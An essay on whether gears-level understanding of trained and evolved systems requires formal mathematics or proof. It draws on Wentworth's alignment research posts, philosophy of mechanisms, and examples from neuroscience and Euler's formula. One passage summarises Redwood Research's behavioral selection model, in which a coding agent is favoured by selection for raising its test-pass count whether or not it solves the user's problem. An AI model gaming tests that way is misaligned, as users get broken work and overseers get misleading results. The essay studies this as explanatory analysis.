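# Does Gears-Level Understanding of Learning Systems Require Formal Mathematics?

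## The question and the exchange that raised it

A gears-level model describes a system's internal parts and how they relate, so it predicts what happens inside the system as well as its outward behaviour. A watchmaker has such a model of a watch. Someone who knows only that the hour hand goes round twice a day has a black-box model, which relates inputs to outputs without describing what lies between them. The name "gears" comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. *Gears in understanding*, the essay that introduced the term, gives the example of a pupil who adds 25 and 18, carries the 1 and gets the right answer without knowing what the 1 represents.

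A learning system, such as a trained neural network or an evolved organism, is one whose structure came from a search process. Nobody designed its internal parts, so anyone who wants a gears-level model of it has to work them out afterwards. Whether that requires formal mathematics is an epistemological question about what kind of explanation such a system needs.

### The exchange

The question in its present form goes back to *The Plan*, which John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them), posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 December 2021. The post sets out his research programme as a series of questions and answers. Wentworth wrote that search processes such as evolution tend to find solutions that are broad (they fill a large region of the possibilities) and robust (small changes in the environment do not break them).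 Informal arguments connect this tendency to several properties of trained and evolved systems: modularity (the division of a network into parts with many connections inside them and few between them), good performance on new cases, compression of information and goal-directedness. But the field lacked good formalisations of those arguments, which engineers would need to make proper use of the properties. Formalising an idea means turning it from words or pictures into a formal model, which is stated in mathematics or code so that its consequences follow from rules rather than from the reader's judgement.

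The next question in the post was "Why do we need formalizations for engineering?" Wentworth first conceded that engineers do not need formalisations as such. They need gears-level understanding, he wrote, because they want conclusions that carry over to new cases. Suppose someone trains many neural networks on different tasks, computes a rough measure of modularity for each and fits a curve to the results. Wentworth expected this black-box model to work well until an engineer built something far outside the range of networks used to fit the curve, as engineers keep doing. Someone who knew why modularity arises could apply the reasoning to the new network and design systems around it without trial and error.

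Wentworth wrote that gears-level understanding "need not involve formal mathematics in general", but that for properties like modularity in trained or evolved systems it "mostly looks like mathematical proofs, or at least informal mathematical arguments". He thought a good answer to why modularity appears in evolved systems should have "the same rough shape as a proof" that it appears in some broad class of them.

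A commenter objected that this only restated the claim. The commenter read Wentworth as saying that engineers need formalisations because they need gears-level understanding, and that formalisation is how one gets it in this domain. The commenter argued that this didn't explain why formalisation should be the way to get it in this domain, since people reach gears-level understanding without it in plenty of others. The objection would not apply, the commenter added, if pretty much any reasonable argument has the same rough shape as a proof.

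Wentworth largely agreed, at least about the post by itself. Citing lack of space, he suggested that readers look at a few posts on gears-level models, then think for themselves about what such a model would look like for an evolved or trained system. One of these posts, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, contrasts a start-up with six months of money left, which wants fast results from black-box methods, with a thousand-year-old vampire, who cares only about permanent, general knowledge. The contrast gives a reason to want gears, but it doesn't show whether the gears of a learning system have to take the form of a proof.

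Wentworth added that he meant an argument precise enough to show when it applies and structured enough to be adapted when conditions change, not just any argument that sounds reasonable. Such an argument is proof-shaped, whether or not it is formal.

### What training and evolution do

A neural network is a large formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers choose the form of the formula and leave the parameters to a search. To guide the search they define a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones over a set of examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. At each step a computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it:

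θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) and η for the step size. Suppose there is one parameter, the loss is (θ − 3)² and the step size is 0.1. At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6 and cuts the loss from 9 to 5.76. The second step moves θ to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network repeats the same operation with billions of parameters, usually estimating the slopes from a small random sample of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

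Gradient descent changes parameters to lower a loss, while natural selection changes genomes and raises fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving offspring. Mutation and recombination produce variants, and those that reproduce more become more common, without anyone computing a slope. Despite their many differences, both are selection processes because they keep or discard changes according to results, with no plan for the internal parts.

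Evolution and stochastic gradient descent are also both local searches, with information only about parameter settings near the ones they have already reached. A reader made this point in a comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest restatement of Wentworth's programme, and contrasted them with an idealised Bayesian learner, which tries every possible setting. Suppose a solution has 1,000 internal pieces that do nothing useful until all of them are in place. The reader argued that a local search would get no sign of progress on the way, so it could only wander, and the number of steps it needs would grow like e^(1000c), where c is a constant that probably depends on the method. If the search can instead assemble the solution in chunks that each lower the loss a little, and the largest chunk has 50 pieces, the number grows like e^(50c). With c at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration,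 a single chunk of 1,000 pieces would take about 10^43 steps, and twenty chunks of 50 would take about 3,000 in total.

The reader also named an exception, the subset parity problem, in which a network has to learn whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of its inputs is odd or even. A guess that has part of the subset right does no better than chance, so no chunk lowers the loss on its own. The reader warned that the mathematics was a sketch that had not been properly derived or tested. Even so, it contains quantities, a condition and a known case where the condition fails, and it is an example of what Wentworth's phrase "informal mathematical arguments" could cover.

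Engineers who train a network to classify images do not include modularity in the loss, and an organism's fitness depends on how many offspring it leaves, however its anatomy is organised. If modularity keeps appearing anyway, something about the search, the environment or the systems themselves must favour it. An engineer who does not know which of these is responsible cannot tell whether the next system will be modular too.

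Wentworth hopes to answer such questions with what he calls selection theorems. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction by another writer, applies the term to any result that shows what the best-adapted agents look like in a particular class of environments. Its main example is the coherence theorems, the standard mathematical arguments for treating a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser. Wentworth considers even these incomplete in important ways. In *Selection Theorems* he expects most of the core ideas to eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems, perhaps one, though he does not treat the programme's value as dependent on this. He also advises newcomers to start with examples of evolved agents and the conditions that produced them.

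Other researchers explain the results of selection with a diagram and no theorem. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is about which patterns of thinking training will leave in an AI system. Redwood reasons that selection favours a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, and that some patterns start with an advantage. The worked example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a second model. A reader who follows the arrows from pattern to behaviour to reward can see that selection favours anything that raises the test count, whether or not it solves the user's problem. The diagram shows parts and their consequences, which is much of what people want from gears. It is harder to judge by eye how far the diagram would still apply if the training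 method changed.

### Three claims

Wentworth's two concessions, that gears-level understanding need not be mathematical in general and that informal mathematical arguments may do, confine the dispute to one domain. Within that domain, the debate still runs together three claims:

- Formal proofs are necessary for gears-level understanding of learning systems (the proof claim).
- Proof-shaped arguments are necessary for it, whether or not anyone writes them out formally (the shape claim).
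- Formal models are useful for reaching it (the usefulness claim).

Neither party to the exchange holds the proof claim. Wentworth came close to it in the remark that prompted the question, where he wrote that engineers would need the formalisations, but he withdrew that claim in his answer. People who want guarantees about AI systems are more inclined to insist on proof. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, has proposed "provable contracts" and other formally verified techniques to protect infrastructure from malicious AI. But his concern is assurance, which is possible without understanding. A computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification without anyone learning why programs of that type work.

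Wentworth claims that gears-level understanding in this domain "mostly" looks like proof or informal mathematics. Without asserting the opposite, the objector complains that Wentworth gave a reason to prefer gears-level models to black-box ones but no reason to think that the gears of a learning system must take this form.

Wentworth also holds the usefulness claim, and the objector does not dispute it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues for theory on the grounds that engineering works well in exactly those fields where people already understand the foundations, because theory narrows down what there is to try. Wentworth's own example in *The Plan* complicates this broad generalisation about the history of technology, because failed attempts to build amplifiers drove the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He accepts this, gives engineering a large part in producing theory, and counts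 a theory that fails in practice as a sign of remaining confusion.

Another exchange under the 2021 post better shows what formalisation might add. A reader doubted that selection favours robust solutions as well as broad ones, since neither evolution nor gradient descent has any memory of how the environment used to vary. Wentworth answered that both processes work from many random samples, and that this variety selects for robustness. The reader replied that this kind of robustness still seemed to be the same as breadth. They had trouble telling whether they were discussing one property or two. With written definitions they would have had to settle that question, though more careful prose might have been enough.

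There is also a case against formalising early. One critic, commenting on the 2025 update, compared Wentworth's method to leaping from a few examples to a general theory, a habit Francis Bacon condemned in the Aristotelians. The critic thought the resulting theory of abstraction was too simple and probably of little use, and recommended closely studying many particular cases first. The critic said they had stopped following the work in detail, so the comment is weak evidence about Wentworth's results. But the warning about method applies directly to the usefulness claim, because a formal model built on the wrong concepts can be precise and still mislead.

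Different evidence bears on each of the three claims. If an explanation of a learning system in ordinary words still works when conditions change, the proof claim is false. The shape claim can still be true, provided the words were precise enough to show where the explanation would stop working. If a simulation exposes a mistake in a verbal argument, that supports only the usefulness claim, since a more careful verbal argument might have exposed the same mistake.

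### The objector's dilemma

The objector's proviso makes the shape claim hard to defend. On a strict reading, an explanation with the same rough shape as a proof needs explicit definitions, stated premises and a derivation connecting them. That is a substantial demand, and the post offers no support for it. On a loose reading, any reasonable argument qualifies, since it has premises and a conclusion. The claim is then true but nearly empty, because it means only that anyone who understands why something happens can give reasons for it.

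In his reply, Wentworth tries to take a position between the two readings. His two criteria must exclude some explanations that sensible people would otherwise accept, or his claim is no different from the loose reading. The excluded explanations must also be inadequate for learning systems in particular, or the claim is as unsupported as it was on the strict reading. Wentworth stated the criteria but gave no example of either kind of explanation.

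The objector also gives little evidence, saying that people manage without formalisation in many domains but naming none of them. Wentworth had already granted that such domains exist, but the objector can fairly demand an explanation of how learning systems differ from them.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where the domain begins. Organisms are learning systems by the definition above, and physiologists have long explained in words and drawings how the heart moves blood. Wentworth, however, asks why selection produces modularity, or good generalisation, across a whole class of systems, most of which nobody has examined. An explanation of one heart can refer to that heart, and anyone who doubts it can open another and look, but an explanation that covers a class has to indicate which systems belong to it and why the result holds for all of them, which already makes it somewhat like a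 theorem. The shape claim is therefore more plausible for questions about what selection tends to produce than for those about how a particular product of selection works.

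## How gears-level understanding differs from having a formal model

Wentworth's claim and the objection to it both assume that one can tell whether someone has gears-level understanding. Valentine, who wrote *Gears in understanding* in 2017, offered three tests. They concern how tightly the variables in a person's model constrain one another:

- If the model makes a prediction that fails, how much does the failure reveal?
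- How hard is it to imagine one variable being different while the model stays true?
- Could someone who forgot one variable work it out from the others?

Valentine applied the tests for gears-level understanding to an opaque box with a gear at each end. Someone turns the left gear anticlockwise. A person who can't see inside has no reason to expect the right gear to turn one way or the other, and couldn't work out the answer again after forgetting it. If they guess wrong, they learn at most whether the number of gears is odd or even, and only if the box holds a simple chain.

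Then someone opens the box and reveals a row of meshed gears. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so with an odd number of gears the last one turns the same way as the first, and a viewer can work out the answer by counting. If an onlooker called Joe insists that the last gear turns the other way, he and the model can't both be right, however many people agree with him. If it does turn the other way, the viewer has only a few explanations to consider. For example, one of the middle gears might sit on a vertical track and slide upwards instead of turning.

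The same tests distinguish a pupil who adds 25 and 18 by rote from one who understands the method, though both get 43. Five and eight make thirteen, which is three units and one ten, and the carried 1 records the ten. A pupil who knows this but forgets the rule still knows there is another ten to add, and will probably invent something equivalent to carrying. A pupil who learnt by rote and forgets the rule will be stuck. That pupil can also imagine getting the right answer without carrying, while the other sees that leaving out the carry gives 33. If both then count out 25 tokens and 18 tokens and get a total other than 43, the rote learner can conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens, while the pupil with gears-level understanding will be confident that somebody made a mistake in the sum or the count.

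Both pupils have the same formal model, since the addition algorithm is a set of rules that a machine could follow. They differ in how much of it they could reconstruct. Valentine found a similar gap in physics. Newton's laws imply that a spinning gyroscope held up at one end will swing round instead of falling, yet most people find it coherent to imagine a world with the same physics in which it falls. A student may be able to write down the laws and still lack gears for rotation.

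Valentine also distinguished having gears from being accurate, so a model can pass all three tests and still be wrong. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page, last edited in October 2025, still defines the term by how well the parts of a model constrain each other.

### Predictions about the inside

Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) also starts from a gearbox, with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's motion from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the combined winning model is extremely accurate. It would be just as accurate for a box with three gears as for one with five if both turned the wheel in the same way, so nobody could use it to predict what is inside either box. Wentworth takes this as the defining difference, because a gears-level model could predict every output correctly and still be proved false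 by opening the box.

So nobody can fully learn a system's gears from its inputs and outputs alone, though such data can rule out some gears. For example, if the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably contains no significant flywheel.

Gears matter most under distribution shift, when people use a model in conditions that differ from those it was fitted in. Suppose everyone who collected the data turned the crank by hand. If someone attaches a motor, or throws a switch on the lid that disconnects the gears, the competition model has no data on the new setup, but a person who knows the gears can look at what the switch does. Wentworth's real-world example is the Phillips curve, a pattern of low unemployment when inflation was high that held in almost a century of economic data. When central banks pursued more inflation in the 1970s, people came to expect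 it and changed their behaviour, and both inflation and unemployment were high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown from simple models of how individuals form expectations and make decisions.

He thinks Valentine's tests follow from his own definition. If a model has internal parts that make predictions, people can use some parts to work out others, and they learn something when a prediction fails. Arithmetic fits less obviously because it has no inside to look at, unless one counts the tens and units as the inside of the algorithm.

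Neither definition explains why gears are the right parts to choose, when one could also describe the box by its atoms or by its two halves. Wentworth later answered this by counting dimensions. A patch of metal with n atoms has 3n velocity components. Most of the atoms' vibrations fade over a short distance and tell an observer almost nothing about the next gear. The exception is their average motion, which gives the rotation speed. Let A be the motions in the patch, B the motions in some distant part of the machine and s(A) the rotation speed. Then, approximately,

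P(B | A) ≈ P(B | s(A))

Someone who knows gear A's rotation speed would hardly improve their prediction of gear B by learning everything else about A. Statisticians call this conditional independence. A good gear is a chunk of the system whose interactions with everything else can be captured by a low-dimensional summary like this. Electrical engineers design resistors to have such a summary. Chemists summarise a well-mixed solution by its concentrations, but this fails when the liquids separate, as when oil floats on water. The right chunk depends on the question, since nobody can predict the sound a gear will make when struck from its rotation speed.

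Wentworth now thinks this definition is better because it describes how a gears-level model is built, while his earlier one described only which questions such a model can answer. The definition is mathematical, but a watchmaker relies on the same independence between parts without writing it down.

### A threshold or a scale

Valentine treats having gears as a matter of degree, on a spectrum from a "random smattering of unconnected facts" to a "clear axiomatic system with well-defined logical deductions". For example, Valentine's model of their mother is good enough to suggest that she likes learning about history, even if Valentine had forgotten that fact, but not to derive what she is feeling at a given moment.

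Wentworth thinks a model either has gears or doesn't. A commenter had suggested a sliding scale, on which an equation found by experiment for a rolling wheel has more gears than a single good setting, although the physics behind the equation remains a black box. Wentworth replied that every model has a lowest level of pieces whose inner workings it doesn't explain, and a black-box model has only one such piece. Once a model has two, someone has to check that the division is real and that no hidden influence passes between the halves. They can then predict how one half will behave when somebody hits the other with a hammer, even if they have never seen that happen. People can add more gears later, but Wentworth sees the first division as the big change. A reader responded that nearly every model except a look-up table would then have gears, so people would still want to ask how many.

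Wentworth's and Valentine's views lead to different ways of judging how much understanding is enough. In Wentworth's view, crossing the threshold shows very little about whether a model is sufficient. A two-part model is enough if the division is sound and the engineer wants to know how the parts affect each other, but it is useless if the problem is inside one of them. Valentine's view has no threshold, and one checks whether the rest of the model determines the value of each variable that matters.

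Neither Valentine nor Wentworth makes proof a requirement. A proof belongs near the axiomatic end of Valentine's spectrum, but Valentine defends using models far short of that end because people usually have nothing better. Wentworth's threshold is even easier to cross without mathematics, since a plumber crosses it by knowing that a house has separate hot and cold pipes.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

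Philosophers have a similar but older notion, the mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the word emerged in the seventeenth century from Greek and Latin terms for a machine, and the focal point of the modern discussion is a paper by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000). *Thinking about Mechanisms* defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one.

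Machamer and colleagues' detailed example is how a nerve cell loses its negative charge. A voltage change spreads along the membrane and repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of a protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a channel. Another part of the protein folds into the opening, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions then enter the cell and make its interior positive. A reader can see how each step leads to the next, and would notice if one were missing. They add that such descriptions stop at whatever level a field takes as basic, which in molecular biology usually means molecules and ions. These correspond to Wentworth's unopened pieces.

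Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* arranges models on a continuum. At one end are ideally complete descriptions, which would be too detailed to use. At the other are phenomenal models, which reproduce a system's behaviour without showing how it comes about. A mechanism sketch describes some parts and leaves gaps. Gaps marked by question marks or empty boxes in a diagram are harmless because everyone can see them. Craver worries more about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which create an illusion of understanding once people forget that they stand for something unknown. Accounts of neural networks often use these terms.

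Craver also asks whether the parts in a model are the real ones. A how-possibly model describes parts that would produce the right behaviour, and a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. For example, a person can multiply by sliding two logarithmic scales past each other, but most people don't multiply that way. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) treats this distinction as a separate dimension from completeness. "Gears-level" concerns completeness, since a how-possibly model can describe its gears in detail and still be false.

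The best-known case of a formal model without a full mechanism is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the current I across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The four terms are the current that charges the membrane and the currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, each G is the membrane's maximum conductance for an ion, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the corresponding currents would stop. n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine how easily potassium and sodium can cross. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the shape, threshold and speed of a nerve impulse, and won a Nobel Prize for this work.

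They also insisted it was only an empirical description. They had chosen the variables to fit their curves, and thought quite different equations would probably have worked as well. One can read m³h as the probability that three particles have moved into place and a fourth is not blocking the way, but they had no evidence that such particles existed. Even around 1970, as Craver recounts, prominent scientists would ask colleagues who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Researchers later isolated the channels, which are proteins, and learned how they open and close.

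Craver concludes that the equation does not explain the impulse unless someone adds an account of the mechanism. His general reason is that an equation can be rearranged, so its form does not show which quantity is the cause. For example, the formula linking a pendulum's length to its period can be solved for either, though only the length is a cause. By Wentworth's looser standard, the impulse equation has some gears, because it separates the sodium current from the potassium current and experimenters can check each, but it has none below the variables n, m and h.

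Some philosophers don't accept that explanation needs a mechanism. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that some non-mechanistic models of capacities such as object recognition meet the standards for explanation. Other critics complain that mechanists deny explanatory power to regularities such as the ideal gas law.

The LessWrong post *Is "gears-level" just a synonym for "mechanistic"?* proposed switching to "mechanistic", which outsiders would understand. Some people disliked the word because many hear it as a claim that life is meaningless. Others preferred "reductionist", "causal" or "white box".

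One contributor raised a difficulty for any causal reading of gears-level understanding. A person might accept a proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, because an expert vouches for it or because they have followed the steps. Only the person who followed the steps has gears, yet the difference has nothing to do with causes in the subject matter. Another contributor pointed out that conservation of energy rigorously rules out a perpetual-motion machine without showing what is wrong with the particular machine. They added that a proof by contradiction can be uninformative about what happens when the claim changes slightly.

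For physical systems, "gears-level" means roughly what Craver means by "mechanistic", except that the parts need not be real. The term also applies to mathematics, where it is awkward to speak of mechanisms. The perpetual-motion case matters most here because it is a sound derivation from a general law but has no gears.

### Improvement without understanding

People can also improve a system a great deal without gaining a gears-level understanding of it. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* cites an experiment with 140 participants in Lille, published in 2019. The researchers built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Participants tried to make the wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long.

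The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia, or resistance to being spun up, is the sum of each bit of mass times its squared distance from the axle, so moving the weights inwards lowers it, which helps the wheel speed up. Moving the top and right weights outwards can shift the centre of mass and give the wheel a better start, but it also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise.

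Participants worked alone, in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each participant then judged ten pairs of wheels, predicting which wheel would be faster or that they would be equally fast. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The average score on the prediction test was 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Random guessing among the three answers would give about 3.3.

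In another 14 chains, each participant also wrote a short theory for the next participant. Speeds rose at a similar rate and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 one about both and 18 an irrelevant one. Those who read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They answered questions about inertia better than people given no theory, but did worse on questions about the centre of mass. Those who read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The researchers' explanation was that someone who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. Participants given no theory who had built only balanced wheels showed the same weakness on questions about the centre of mass.

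The chains work much like a selection process. Each generation kept what worked, and the wheels improved without a matching improvement in anyone's ability to predict them. Many of the inherited theories correctly described one gear in words, but this drew attention away from the other. An equation for inertia alone could have done the same, so the experiment is not evidence that formal theories would have worked better. Wentworth does think mathematics would be useful here, because the wheel is simple enough to calculate and the same calculation would cover other slopes and weights. He predicts that people would learn more if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels, which the experiment did not require.

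### Degrees of formality

Formality has degrees of its own, which a row of gears can illustrate:

- Words: neighbouring gears turn opposite ways, so an odd number of gears restores the original direction.
- Diagram: a drawing of the gears with an arrow on each, which the reader follows by eye.
- Simulation: a program that takes the number of gears and their teeth, computes each gear's motion in turn and prints the last. It gives an exact answer for every case someone runs.
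- Equations: if gear i has T_i teeth and turns at speed ω_i, then ω_(i+1) = −(T_i / T_(i+1)) ω_i. Multiplying along a row of n gears gives ω_n = (−1)^(n−1) (T_1 / T_n) ω_1.
- Theorem: a general statement with explicit conditions and a proof. In any row of n meshed gears on fixed axles, the last gear turns the same way as the first exactly when n is odd.
- Machine-checked proof: the theorem and every step of its proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check them.

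Words and most diagrams are informal, and everything from the simulation onwards is formal.

The equations show that the tooth counts of the middle gears cancel, which is easy to miss in the verbal version. A box with three gears and a box with five will therefore behave identically if their first and last gears match, which is why no amount of data on the crank and wheel could distinguish Wentworth's two boxes. But the verbal version already included the gears and predicts what someone will see on opening the box, and checking the theorem by machine adds no gears to it.

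### Four combinations

A model can be formal or informal, and it can have gears or lack them. All four combinations occur:

| | Gears | No gears |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | Jaynes's model of Wolf's dice, which links the frequency of each face to the shape of the die | Ptolemy's epicycles, which predict where planets appear without explaining their motion |
| **Informal** | A verbal account of how one nerve cell signals to another | The traditional preparation of manioc, which removes a poison its users did not know about |

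The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and found small but definite biases. A list of how often each face came up would be a formal model without gears. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts how E. T. Jaynes used the same data in 1979 to test physical explanations for the biases. He guessed that the last cut in making a die would be the hardest to get even, which would leave one axis longer or shorter than the other two. He also reasoned that the hollowed-out pips would shift the centre of mass. The white die's data fitted a combination of the pips' effect and a slightly short axis between faces 3 and 4. Anyone who found the die could check the axis with callipers, although the model doesn't predict how much shorter it is.

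Ptolemy placed each planet on a small circle whose centre moves round a larger one. The geometry predicts positions in the night sky but, as Craver reads it, involves no commitment to the circles' existence. Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits, λ = 3645.6 n²/(n² − 4), also predicts without describing a mechanism. Setting n to 3 gives 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but nothing in the formula refers to the inside of an atom. Scaling laws similarly predict a neural network's loss from its size and training data without describing how the network works. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, deriving a description of a phenomenon from other generalisations is not enough to explain it. Whether a model has gears also depends on how it is interpreted. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's geometry but believed that real spheres carried the planets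 round would have had a model with gears, though false ones.

The account of the nerve cells takes one sentence. A cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. A reader can infer from this that a drug blocking the receptors will stop the signal even while the first cell keeps releasing molecules. Verbal accounts of DNA replication have gears in the same sense.

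Manioc is a starchy root that contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans developed long preparation methods that removed the poison, without knowing the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa and left out the steps that seemed pointless, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill. The traditional method worked, but nobody could have used it to predict whether a different recipe would be safe. With a chemical model, people can test new recipes or breed plants with less cyanide.

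Every cell of the table contains an example, so either gears-level understanding or a formal model can exist without the other. Evolution produced both the synapse and the heart, and people can describe the gears of each in words, which counts against the proof claim.

### What gears cost

*Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* uses a maze to illustrate the effort it takes to build a gears-level model. People usually solve a maze by trying paths and turning back at dead ends. They could instead look for a long line of walls with a single gap. Any route from one side of the line to the other must pass through that gap, wherever the route starts and finishes. Finding the line may take as long as solving the maze, so it is worthwhile only for someone who will solve the same maze many times.

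Wentworth sees the same trade-off in business. A company that refinances car loans can test hundreds of advertisements and keep the best, or it can study credit records to learn who its customers are. Testing is cheaper and brings direct benefits, but a winning advertisement loses its value as the audience changes. Knowledge about borrowers is more likely to stay valid, and it may lead to an advertisement nobody had thought to try.

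Playing devil's advocate in *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk to the LessWrong community, the entrepreneur mr-hire argued that gears-level understanding is usually a waste outside a person's main field and most important problems. In other areas, he suggested, people can get 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort by learning which problems a model applies to and which kinds of solution it yields. When they need the details, they can hire someone who knows them or learn just the part they need. He gave no measurements to support these percentages.

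One audience member argued that gears-level understanding takes less effort with practice, because a few core abstractions carry over from field to field. Another doubted that anyone could tell from inputs and outputs alone whether a model fits a new problem. mr-hire granted that knowing the gears probably lets people apply a model more widely, but he didn't change his estimate. When asked how to test this, he proposed observing people who are good at solving problems.

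His advice leaves most of Wentworth's case intact for engineers who design neural networks, since those networks are their main field. But Wentworth's argument about effort compares having gears with having none, and formalisation takes separate effort. The fact about the gap in the wall is a small theorem that anyone who has found the wall can state in a sentence. Proving it in Lean would take far longer and would not help anyone get through the maze.

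## What an argument needs to have the shape of a proof

Wentworth's two criteria for proof-shaped arguments can be shortened to precision and structure. The arguments must be precise enough for people to find "the boundaries of their necessary conditions". Their parts must fit together clearly enough that people can adapt the arguments to a new case or model without starting over. An argument in plain words could meet both criteria, and a published proof might meet only one.

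### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result holds whenever the condition does. It is necessary if the result never holds without it. An ordinary proof derives a result from some assumptions, which shows that they are sufficient but not whether the result can hold without them. For example, one can prove that every number divisible by 4 is even, but divisibility by 4 is not necessary, since 6 is also even.

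"Necessary conditions" is therefore a surprising thing to ask of a proof, and Wentworth could mean any of three things:

- The argument needs the condition, because one of its steps fails without it. Going through the steps is enough to find such conditions.
- The general claim needs the condition. Showing this takes a counterexample, in which the condition fails, the other assumptions hold and the result is false.
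- The result needs the condition and never occurs otherwise. Showing this takes a proof of the converse, from the result back to the condition.

In his reply, Wentworth wrote about knowing exactly when an argument applies, which concerns only the assumptions the argument depends on. In the original post, he also wanted an explanation of modularity to include why its conditions are necessary, and going through the steps of a proof would not provide that.

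### Euler's formula and its exceptions

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Lakatos (1963) retold the later history of the formula as an argument between a teacher and a class, with the real events in the footnotes.

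The teacher's proof is based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. It treats the solid as a hollow shape made of thin rubber:

1. Flattening: cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Triangulating: draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube now gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
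3. Removing: take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal costs either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The total was therefore 1 after flattening, and 2 before it.

The pupils doubt every step. One takes a triangle out of the middle of the flattened cube. This removes no edges or corners, so the total drops to 0. The teacher replies that he meant only boundary triangles. The pupil then removes boundary triangles in an order that leaves two separate triangles, with a total of 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. In the end the teacher claims only that some order works, and another pupil asks how to find it. Lakatos calls these cases local counterexamples because they refute a step in the proof but not the formula, which still holds for the cube.

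Other cases refute the formula itself. The mathematician Lhuilier found one about a year after Cauchy's proof, in a friend's mineral collection, where some translucent crystals contained opaque ones. A cube with a cubic hollow has the same form. If you cut a face from either the inner or outer surface, the rest will not lie flat. Lhuilier also described a solid like a picture frame. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, point out that a rubber picture frame would inflate into a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus won't lie flat after losing one face either.

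Triangulating also assumes that each new line divides a face in two. Suppose a small cube sits in the middle of a larger cube's top face, leaving a ring exposed. A line from the ring's outer boundary to its inner boundary adds an edge but doesn't divide the ring, so it adds no face.

| Solid | V − E + F | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | None |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | The surface is in one piece |
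| Picture frame with edges at its corner joints | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | The solid has no tunnel |
| Small cube on a larger cube's face | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | No face has a hole in it |
| Picture frame whose front and back are single flat rings | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | The solid has no tunnel, and no face has a hole in it |

The last solid satisfies the formula although two assumptions fail, because their effects cancel out. The jointed frame shows that the general claim needs the assumption about tunnels, but an individual solid can satisfy the formula without it. So we can expect the result where the argument applies, but it may also hold elsewhere. Similarly, a network outside the range of a theorem about modularity might be modular for another reason.

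Cauchy's proof has plenty of structure, since one extra step extends it to the jointed frame. If we saw through the frame at one joint and cover the two cut ends with new faces, the four corners and four edges around the joint now appear twice. This doesn't change V − E + F, but the two new faces raise it by 2. The result is a bent bar with no tunnel, so Cauchy's argument applies. V − E + F is therefore 2 for the bar and was 0 for the frame. Repeating the step gives 2 − 2g for a solid with g tunnels. If a solid has several separate surfaces, their totals add, so the hollow cube gives 4.

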